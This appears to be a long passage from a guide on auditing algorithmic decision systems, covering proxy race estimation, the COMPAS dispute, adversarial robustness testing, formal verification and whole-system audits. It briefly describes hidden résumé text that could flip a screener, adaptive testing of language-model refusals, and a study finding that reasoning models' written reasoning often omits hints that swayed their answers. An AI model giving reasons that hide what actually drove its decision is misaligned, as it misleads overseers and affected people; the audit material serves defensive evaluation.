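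This happens because Yuan and Wang's generator keeps the strongest links between pairs of columns and drops most of the others, so a weaker link between sex and some predictor can disappear. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) explains why the damage can be worse for some groups. A generator may be able to represent the patterns in one group but be too simple for those in another. It also has fewer records to learn from when a group is small, and privacy noise is larger relative to that group's counts. Training a separate generator for each group can help capture each group's patterns, but it leaves each generator with less data.

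Synthetic records are useful for testing the auditor's software before the real data arrives. They should not decide whether a system is fair.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many companies don't know their users' race or ethnicity, and US law generally bars lenders from asking for it except on mortgage applications. Voluntary surveys leave large gaps. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

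Auditors therefore often estimate race from a proxy, which is other information that correlates with it. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

P(group given surname and area) = P(group given surname) × P(area given group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White, and the applicant's area is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all White Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for Black and 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.012 ÷ 0.014, or 86%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement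 with Ally Bank.

#### How proxies distort a gap

Wrong labels mix the groups together. Suppose two ethnic groups have selection rates of 50% and 35%, a gap of 15 percentage points, but a fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47% and 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%. The measured gap is only 9 points, so a screener that exceeds a 10-point limit appears to meet it.

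This calculation assumes that the errors are random, and they usually aren't. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared proxy labels with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. Its version of the method also used first names, but still labelled almost a third of Black voters as White. The paper then looked at average car insurance premiums by postal area, age and gender. With reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Random errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with proxy race it was $3.42.

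The proxy exaggerated the gap because both its errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. Insurance prices by postal area are an extreme case, since race could affect them only through place, age and gender. But the problem also arises elsewhere. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent areas as White, and that proxy errors biased measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

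Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that auditors can be unable to measure a gap between groups even without labelling errors. For example, if half of the applicants in an area belong to each of two groups and half of all applicants pass, the passes could all have gone to either group or been split evenly. The totals are the same in each case, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the gap in pass rates. The auditor can only calculate the range of gaps that fit the evidence.

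In a test on mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known, an auditor using county and income as proxies for race would get ranges that contained the true gaps but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Surnames would have made the proxy stronger, but the data didn't include them. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but it prevents an auditor from presenting a guess about race as a measurement.

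#### Matching data without revealing it

LinkedIn's system keeps estimates of its members' race and ethnicity separate from the model's results. One team holds the estimates, which combine BISG probabilities with deliberately randomised survey answers, and a product team holds the scores and outcomes. The teams encrypt LinkedIn members' identifiers so that they can match records without seeing whom they belong to. The first team then calculates weighted totals from the encrypted results, and the product team can decrypt only those totals. Someone with an estimated 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member of that group, so nobody receives a single racial label.

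This protects members' privacy, but the estimates can still be wrong, and both teams work for LinkedIn. An outside auditor could adapt the method by having a separate body hold the demographic data. Osoba and colleagues note that Airbnb has used an outside organisation to estimate race for its own audits. Where possible, the auditor should ask a random sample of applicants which demographic group they belong to and use the answers to measure errors in the estimates.

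### What the COMPAS dispute was about

An auditor can collect a system's outputs without the company's cooperation, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from a Florida sheriff's office. The office's records also gave each person's race. The reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

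| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of White defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. ProPublica cited these false positive rates as evidence of bias. But among people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants did reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, defended COMPAS with measures of this second kind. Both kinds of measure can be calculated from the same eight counts, which are the numbers of Black and White defendants with each rating who did and did not reoffend.

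The two results are compatible because of an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × true positive rate

Here b is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the positive predictive value. In this data, b was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If COMPAS had a PPV and a true positive rate of 0.6 for both groups, its false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. Unless its predictions are perfect, a tool can't equalise PPV, true positive rates and false positive rates between groups that reoffend at different rates. Seeing the source code would not have changed this, so the central disagreement was about which definition of fairness should apply.

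Other parts of the dispute did result from limited access. ProPublica reported that Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The reporters therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect of race. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for age, sex, criminal record and whether the defendant later reoffended. With the formula and each defendant's answers, they could have checked which inputs produced that difference.

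After other researchers published a study of COMPAS in 2018, the company, by then trading as equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that they had wrongly described the tool as using 137 inputs. It said most of the 137 items were not predictors of risk. Outsiders could not verify this without the formula.

ProPublica had to assemble its own data, which was also open to challenge. In a sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75% had incorrect matches between scores and criminal records. Northpointe also criticised their choice of cases. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including some people with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis, on the grounds that the method took time into account. A complete official file would have prevented much of this dispute.

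Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to poor access. The arguments over COMPAS's inputs and records did stem largely from poor access, but better access could not have settled the main dispute. It also would not have fixed the outcome measure, since an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and some crimes never lead to an arrest. Having the scores did help the reporters answer one objection. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the disparity in false positives grew from about 2:1 to 3:1, so their finding did not depend on the lower cut-off.

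### Accepting or refusing an audit dataset

An auditor should agree the fairness measure and its limit before opening the file, then check the following points.

| Check | Accept | Refuse or send back |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Enough in each group for the gap in question, and at least several hundred | A large total with a tiny minority group |
| Choice of cases | All cases from a stated period, or a random sample | Cases the company picked without a stated rule |
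| Form of the output | Scores, decisions and the threshold in force | Decisions alone, if the threshold may change |
| True outcomes | A stated source that covers rejected people too | Error rates based only on people who passed |
| Group membership | Self-reported, or a proxy with measured errors and a range of possible gaps | Proxy labels presented as fact |
| Missing values | Similar, low rates in every group | Rates that differ between groups, with no explanation |
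| Predictors | Every input, if the auditor must run the model | An unknown number of deleted columns |
| Privacy noise | Group totals with ε and the approximate group sizes stated | Noise of unknown size, or noise that could hide the gap |
| Synthetic records | Only for testing software | Any use as a substitute for real records |

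## Looking inside the model to test robustness and explanations

When an auditor runs the screener on test résumés and finds no failures, what they can conclude depends on how they chose the résumés.

### What a clean run of queries proves

Suppose the vendor claims that saving a Word résumé as a PDF never changes the decision. The auditor converts 3,000 résumés picked at random from the retail chain's files, and no decision changes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

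upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The chain receives about 1,000 applications a month, so about one decision a month could still be changed. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure. The bound applies only to résumés like the ones sampled, so it becomes less reliable if different people start applying.

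The bound only limits how common failures are, so it doesn't help against an adversary, who needs just one. Suppose one in a million of the short texts an applicant could hide in a résumé turns a rejection into a pass. A test with 3,000 random texts has a 0.3% chance of including one that works. But an applicant who wants to beat the screener doesn't pick texts at random, and once someone finds a text that works, others can copy it.

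### Defining adversarial robustness

Most research on this problem uses image classifiers, because a small change to a picture is easy to measure. A classifier f is adversarially robust at an input x, whose correct label is y, if

f(x′) = y for every valid input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the adversary may make. With a common choice of d, setting ε to 8/255 means that each colour value in the picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test items for which the condition holds.

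For a table of applicants' details, the auditor also has to specify which changes are realistic, since years of experience, for example, can't be negative. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general condition, that similar inputs must get similar outputs. This also covers individual fairness when the inputs are two similar applicants.

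A search for failures can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. If the auditor finds a damaging change for 40% of the images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better search might lower that limit.

### What scores and gradients add

An auditor who sees only the model's decisions gets little guidance until a change to the input flips the label. With scores, the auditor can make a small random change, keep it if the score for the correct label falls, and try again. Gradients make this search much more efficient. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and measuring how the score responds to each one would take about that many queries. An auditor with the weights can compute all the responses in one backward pass through the network.

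*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper tested models hardened by adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data. The tests could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often three tests changed the label given by two of these models, ResNet-50 and the much larger Swin-L.

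| Test | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignFlip | Decisions | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | Scores and gradients | 43.84% | 25.98% |

An auditor limited to scores would have reported that ResNet-50 kept the same label for 84% of images, when the true figure was at most 56%. The comparison is imperfect because AutoAttack combines four tests, including a version of Square Attack. Doubling the number of queries did not close the gap. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the queries for two other methods on a hardened model, the success rates rose by 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points.

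Against an ordinary ResNet-50 without this training, methods without access to the model's internals changed up to 90% of labels, using substitute models alone or combined with queries. Black-box tests can therefore expose a fragile model, but they overstate the robustness of a hardened one. Choosing substitutes well helps somewhat. One method's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when its substitutes included hardened models.

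#### Gradients can mislead

Internal access doesn't guarantee a good test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to test 49 models from published papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of the models, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The researchers who originally tested the models had full access to them, so the fault lay in their tests.

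One model's robust accuracy was 89.5% under a gradient-based test, 35.8% under Square Attack, and zero under a second gradient-based test. A common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, where the gradients don't lead the test to failures that exist. Croce and Hein describe a very confident classifier whose gradients were so small that the computer rounded almost all of them to zero. Dividing the classifier's raw scores by a constant made the gradients usable again without changing any decision.

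*Square Attack* (2019) doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It did much worse than the best gradient-based test on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.7% under the gradient-based test. But on nine models that classify handwritten digits, it did at least as well as every gradient-based test in the bundle. An auditor with full access should therefore still run tests that use only queries.

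These comparisons are old, but the method they produced is still standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack because it meets much of an earlier checklist, under which researchers should use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and confirm that each has run long enough. Software can also warn of masking, and the tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases. The same work reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across different types of change, averaged over ten models, so robustness to one type is weak evidence of robustness to another.

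#### The current state of hardened models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 186 hardened image classifiers listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack, when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the 30 listed models average 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack.

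Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The hardened CIFAR-10 models tested with the 8/255 limit were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Papers on hardened models rarely report this loss. If a vendor presents a robustness figure, the auditor should ask how accurate the same design is without hardening, because the additional errors affect users even if nobody attacks the system.

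### What the weights make it possible to prove

An auditor who has the model's weights can sometimes use a proof instead of searching for inputs that make the model fail. Formal verification software takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the set, including those an adversary would choose.

The simplest method tracks the range of values that each part of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows its weakness with an example. Two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the results. The answer is always 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2. The method records only that a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, and ignores that both depend on the same inputs,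 so it calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the answer. It therefore can't prove the true claim that the answer stays below 3. Methods of this type may return "unknown", but they don't approve a false claim.

Complete methods go further by splitting a problem into smaller cases until they have settled each one, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is another limit, since the standard software must hold the weights and its working tables on a single graphics processor.

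*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. However, many of the networks were small or simplified. The two vision transformers, image models related to modern language models, had only two and three layers. They classified about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best unhardened models reach 99.5%.

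One set of problems came from 60,000 checks on six hardened image classifiers. The winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each check and still ran out of time on 2,994. Timeouts can limit what an auditor can conclude. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the tool proved robustness for 66.0% of images with one network and timed out on 6.6%, so robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it could be more robust than the first even though its certified figure is lower.

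The competition included small sentence classifiers that receive each sentence as 30 numbers produced by a separate language model. The researchers reworded each sentence, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether every point in the box got the same label. A proof that every point does doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers. A proof about the résumé screener's scoring model would likewise leave out the parser.

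Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. An auditor who relies on a proof should confirm it with a second tool.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a robustness guarantee for much larger networks by changing the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how it works.

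1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise level is σ (sigma).
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label has a large enough majority, no change within a certain distance can overturn it. This distance is the certified radius:

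R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A radius of 1 would allow one pixel to change by 255, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 each.

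An auditor can calculate the certificate using only queries, without knowing the network's design. The usual limits of random trials don't apply because the system's answer is itself a vote over random trials. A form of the 3/n problem remains, however, because even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the auditor can't conclude that p_A is exactly 1. This caps the radius at about 4σ.

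More noise raises the cap but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was right about 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 3, the figures fell to 12% and 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Raising the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier got fewer images right.

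An auditor who receives such a certificate should check what it leaves out:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier. If the vendor certifies that version and sells the original, the certificate is worthless to the buyer.
- It covers one measure of distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. A slight rotation of a picture can exceed the radius.
- It guarantees that the label stays the same, which is no comfort if the label is wrong.
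- It has a small chance of being false, 0.1% per image in most of these experiments.
- The system may decline to answer when the vote is close, and an adversary can try to cause that.

The method also works only on inputs where adding noise makes sense. Adding 0.3 to an applicant's years of experience is reasonable, but there is no obvious way to add 0.3 to a job title.

### Language models

Gradients are harder to use for searching text than for searching images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. According to Casper and colleagues, some query-based methods therefore compete well with gradient-based ones on language models. The two kinds of method also tend to find different kinds of failure, so neither can replace the other.

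A fixed list of test prompts makes a language model look more robust than it is. The developer may have trained the model on similar prompts, and a real adversary changes approach after each refusal. In an adaptive test, the testers also change approach after each refusal, within an agreed limit on time and queries. If a vendor reports that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, the auditor should ask who chose the requests and whether the testers could adapt them to the model's responses. Even an adaptive test shows only what those testers found within that limit.

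### When an explanation is plausible but wrong

An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. The applicant who scored 0.58 was told that a fourteen-month employment gap had lowered her score by 0.09. Recruiters would find this explanation plausible, since many of them dislike such gaps.

The auditor can test the explanation by editing the résumé to close the gap and scoring it again. A new score of 0.67 would support the explanation, while 0.59 would mean that something else, such as her part-time work, accounted for most of the reduction in her score.

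Changing one factor at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the screener rejects anyone who has less than three years of retail experience or an employment gap of more than a year, and an applicant has both problems. Closing the gap doesn't help her, and neither does adding experience, so neither factor appears to matter. Changing both together would reveal the rule. But a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs to try, and the real cause may involve three or more inputs.

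Casper and colleagues note that a dishonest company can also make a harmful decision look innocent by exploiting explanation methods that alter inputs. The altered inputs often look unlike real ones, so a system can treat them differently.

Internal access allows other tests of the same explanation.

- *Scramble the weights.* If the explanation barely changes when the auditor replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it doesn't depend on what the model learned.
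- *Replace an activation.* The auditor finds the activations that carry information about the gap and swaps in those from a copy of the résumé without a gap. If the score doesn't move, that information did not drive the score.
- *Look for information the model shouldn't have.* The auditor trains a small classifier, or probe, to guess an applicant's sex from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the model has the information, but it may not use it.

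The last two tests can also go wrong. A model may store the same information in several places, so replacing one copy changes nothing. A probe can learn a shortcut that fails on new cases, as happened with the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built from models' hidden layers.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a screener used such a model, each rejection could come with a page of reasons. Those reasons are also outputs, and the model may not have relied on them to reach its decision. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' justifications of their decisions tend not to match how the models made those decisions.

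*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

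Both models are now old, so auditors shouldn't apply the percentages to current ones. An auditor can repeat the experiment on the system under audit using only queries. For the screener, the auditor could add the line "referred by a current employee" to 500 résumés, find those whose decision changes, and count how many of their written reasons mention the referral. If few do, the retail chain shouldn't use those reasons to justify rejections.

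A good result would be weaker evidence, because a model that discloses the influence of referrals may still not disclose the influence of age or sex. The auditor also needs access to the model's full reasoning, because some companies show users only a summary.

### The case against demanding full access

Internal tests often depend on the design of the model. Many models for tabular data, for example, consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that other certification methods assumed a particular type of network or needed extensive adaptation for new ones. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had a standard component replaced, as in earlier verification work. If a regulator wrote one verifier into its rules, that verifier might not work on the next generation of models.

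This is a good reason not to prescribe a tool, but a weaker reason to refuse access. An auditor with the full model can choose a test that suits it, and can read a small decision tree directly. New tools are becoming quicker to build. Ladner and colleagues report that two researchers used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck, the competition's second-placed verifier, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. For models too large to verify, Gupta and colleagues compare the decisions a system makes in use and flag similar inputs that got different outputs. Their method worked on networks with more than 350 million parameters, but it can't detect a failure until the system receives the inputs that reveal it.

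Some internal results are hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues, who favour deeper access, concede that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models. Two experts could disagree about whether the same activations show that the screener encodes an applicant's sex. This is a strong objection to probes, but it doesn't apply to a gradient-based search, which produces a specific input that makes the model fail, and anyone who can query the model can confirm the failure.

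The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the test. Certifying one ImageNet picture by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so 10,000 pictures would have taken about 300 hours on their hardware. The 2,994 timeouts in the verification study used more than 800 hours of computing without producing an answer. Gradient-based searches need much less computation. In AutoAttack, each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Refusing auditors access to gradients can therefore make the search for failures weaker and increase the computation it needs.

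The most serious objection to letting auditors look inside a model is that the model could leak. A leak can put a vendor out of business and, if the model is dangerous, harm the public. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their tests on the developer's computers, remotely or in a secure room, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. They admit that remote access of this kind is still an open research problem, because an auditor could use some internal outputs to reconstruct the weights.

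Most audits don't need every kind of access at once. To test the claim that hidden text in a résumé can't turn a rejection into a pass, the auditor could send a search program to the vendor, which would run it on the model and return only the résumés that succeeded. The weights would stay on the vendor's computers. But the auditor would need a way to confirm that the vendor ran the program on the model it sells and returned everything the search found.

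## Testing the whole system where it is used

A search of the vendor's model, however thorough, misses faults in the rest of the system, which can also deny someone an interview. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare the problem to the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots were not properly trained to counter its errors.

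Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that calling a model fair on its own is a category error. An audit therefore has to name the setting as well as the product, because the same screener at another chain, with a different threshold and different recruiters, is a different system.

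### Mapping the parts

The auditor first lists everything between the applicant and the decision. Suppose the vendor has added a language model that reads each résumé and summarizes it for the recruiter.

| Part | In the screener | A fault that a test of the scoring model would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input collection | The upload page and the parser | The page fails on some phones, so those applicants never get a score |
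| Models | The scoring model and the language model | The summary contradicts the score |
| Retrieved documents | The job description that the language model looks up | An old version asks for a degree the job no longer requires |
| Instructions | The standing prompt for the language model | The chain adds "prefer recent graduates", which disadvantages older people |
| Filters | A rule that removes duplicate applications | It deletes different people who have the same name |
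| Tools | A function that checks job dates against an online profile | It returns an error for people who have no profile |
| Threshold | 0.60 | One region uses 0.70 without telling head office |
| Interface | The recruiter's screen | It sorts by score, and recruiters rarely reach the end of the list |
| People | The recruiters | They overturn rejections more often for some groups |

Public records sometimes show part of how a system is used. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes Smart Check, a tool that Amsterdam tested for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The entry lists the data the tool received and the staff who acted on its output. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also send an application for investigation when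 the tool had not flagged it, so an auditor who followed only the flagged cases would have missed some investigations.

### Three passes can add up to a fail

Suppose the retail chain adds an online test and a recruiter's review after the screener, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Each stage passes 80% of the men who reach it and 72% of the women, so the impact ratio at each stage is 0.90, above the four-fifths limit.

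| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| Online test | 640 | 518 | 0.81 |
| Recruiter's review | 512 | 373 | 0.73 |

The whole process fails, because 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73. Three auditors who each examined one stage would all have passed it.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one is calculated from the people who reached that stage. Suppose the online test has a ratio of 0.90 when tested on all applicants, but everyone it would reject has already been rejected by the screener. In practice, the test then removes nobody. The auditor therefore needs to follow the same applicants through every stage, which requires an identifier that links their records.

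Small robustness faults build up in the same way. If five parts each handle 98% of applications correctly and their failures are unrelated, only about 90% of applications go through all five without a fault.

### Fairness under composition

Dwork and Ilvento studied this problem mathematically in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They mainly used individual fairness, judging separately for each task how similar two people are.

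One of their examples is a website with room for one advertisement. A jobs advertiser and a grocery delivery service each decide whether to bid for a visitor's attention. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, then:

chance of seeing the job advertisement = (1 − chance that the grocery service bids) × chance that the jobs advertiser bids

Suppose two people are equally qualified, so the jobs advertiser bids for each with a probability of 0.8. The grocery service bids for the first with a probability of 0.5 and for the second, who buys fewer groceries, with a probability of 0.1. The first person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and the second sees it 72% of the time, although each advertiser treated them fairly by the standard of its own task.

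Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for choosing the winner does not remove the problem. For any two tasks in which people differ, there are classifiers that are fair alone and unfair together under every such rule. The theorem does not show how often this happens, but they cite field studies that found the same pattern in real advertising.

Group measures can mislead in both directions when systems combine. Suppose a college admits each applicant in group B with probability 0.75. In group A, it admits half the applicants with certainty and the other half with probability 0.5, so both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the chance of at least one offer is 93.75% in group B and 87.5% in group A. The groups now differ, even though individual applicants' chances are closer together than they were with one college.

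It is a more serious error for a measure to miss a real gap. If a home-goods company outbids the jobs advertiser for new mothers, fewer women see the job advertisement. The jobs advertiser can restore the balance by bidding more for women in general, but the extra advertisements go to women without children. The figures for men and women then match, but new mothers still don't see the advertisement. An employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

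A simple repair for the advertising case is for the website to pick one advertiser at random before looking at who the visitor is, then let only that advertiser decide. This keeps each task fair without changing either classifier, but fewer people see an advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components which seem unfair can combine into a fair system, so a failed component test doesn't prove that the system is unfair.

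### Errors that come from leaving out the setting

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that result from leaving out social context. The framing trap is omitting part of the system that determines the outcome, such as the judge who reads a risk score. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail, which Selbst and colleagues warn can happen even between two courts.

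In the formalism trap, people treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. A wrong rejection by a résumé screener can end someone's chances of getting the job, while a wrong pass gives the employer a little extra work. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep a person in jail. The mathematics doesn't determine which error matters more. In the ripple effect trap, people overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of those around it, and in the solutionism trap, they assume that the answer must be technical.

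These are warnings about how to frame an audit, and they don't supply a test. They mainly help an auditor decide what to include on the map.

### What published system audits cover

Davis and colleagues reviewed research on audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, not just the model. They collected 4,259 documents by searching six databases in November 2024 and adding papers from their own collection. They removed duplicates and retracted papers. Three reviewers then screened the rest, and two votes decided whether each document went forward. The final set contained 58 documents.

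Almost two-thirds of these papers proposed a new audit method rather than applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%. Although 87.9% examined data or other inputs, only 51.7% included the setting in which people used the system. Few examined qualities that arise from combining a system's parts. About 10% examined whether the parts were compatible, and 7% examined who had the authority to oversee decisions. Some papers claimed to audit a system but reported only the model's accuracy.

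These gaps exist partly because access is divided among different companies. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors, and almost three-quarters took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Developers and the companies using their models rarely worked together to trace a fault through the whole supply chain.

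The review covers what researchers reported doing in their papers, not how well the audits worked. It also relied mostly on academic databases and missed anything published after 2024, so it probably undercounts audits by companies and community groups.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), so the researchers could compare past scores with what had happened to the patients.

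The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study, and they disagreed partly about the outcome measure because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

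Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. A hospital could not have used a single figure from the developer to predict where in that range its own result would fall.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the first at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could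 miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at thresholds chosen for each site, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The model's usefulness also depended on how quickly the laboratory returned blood tests. Without a standard blood count, its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result arrived. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. If the model gave no useful warning for any of them, its detection rate at Michigan falls from 60% of the included cases to about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). A faster blood test could improve that figure without any change to the model.

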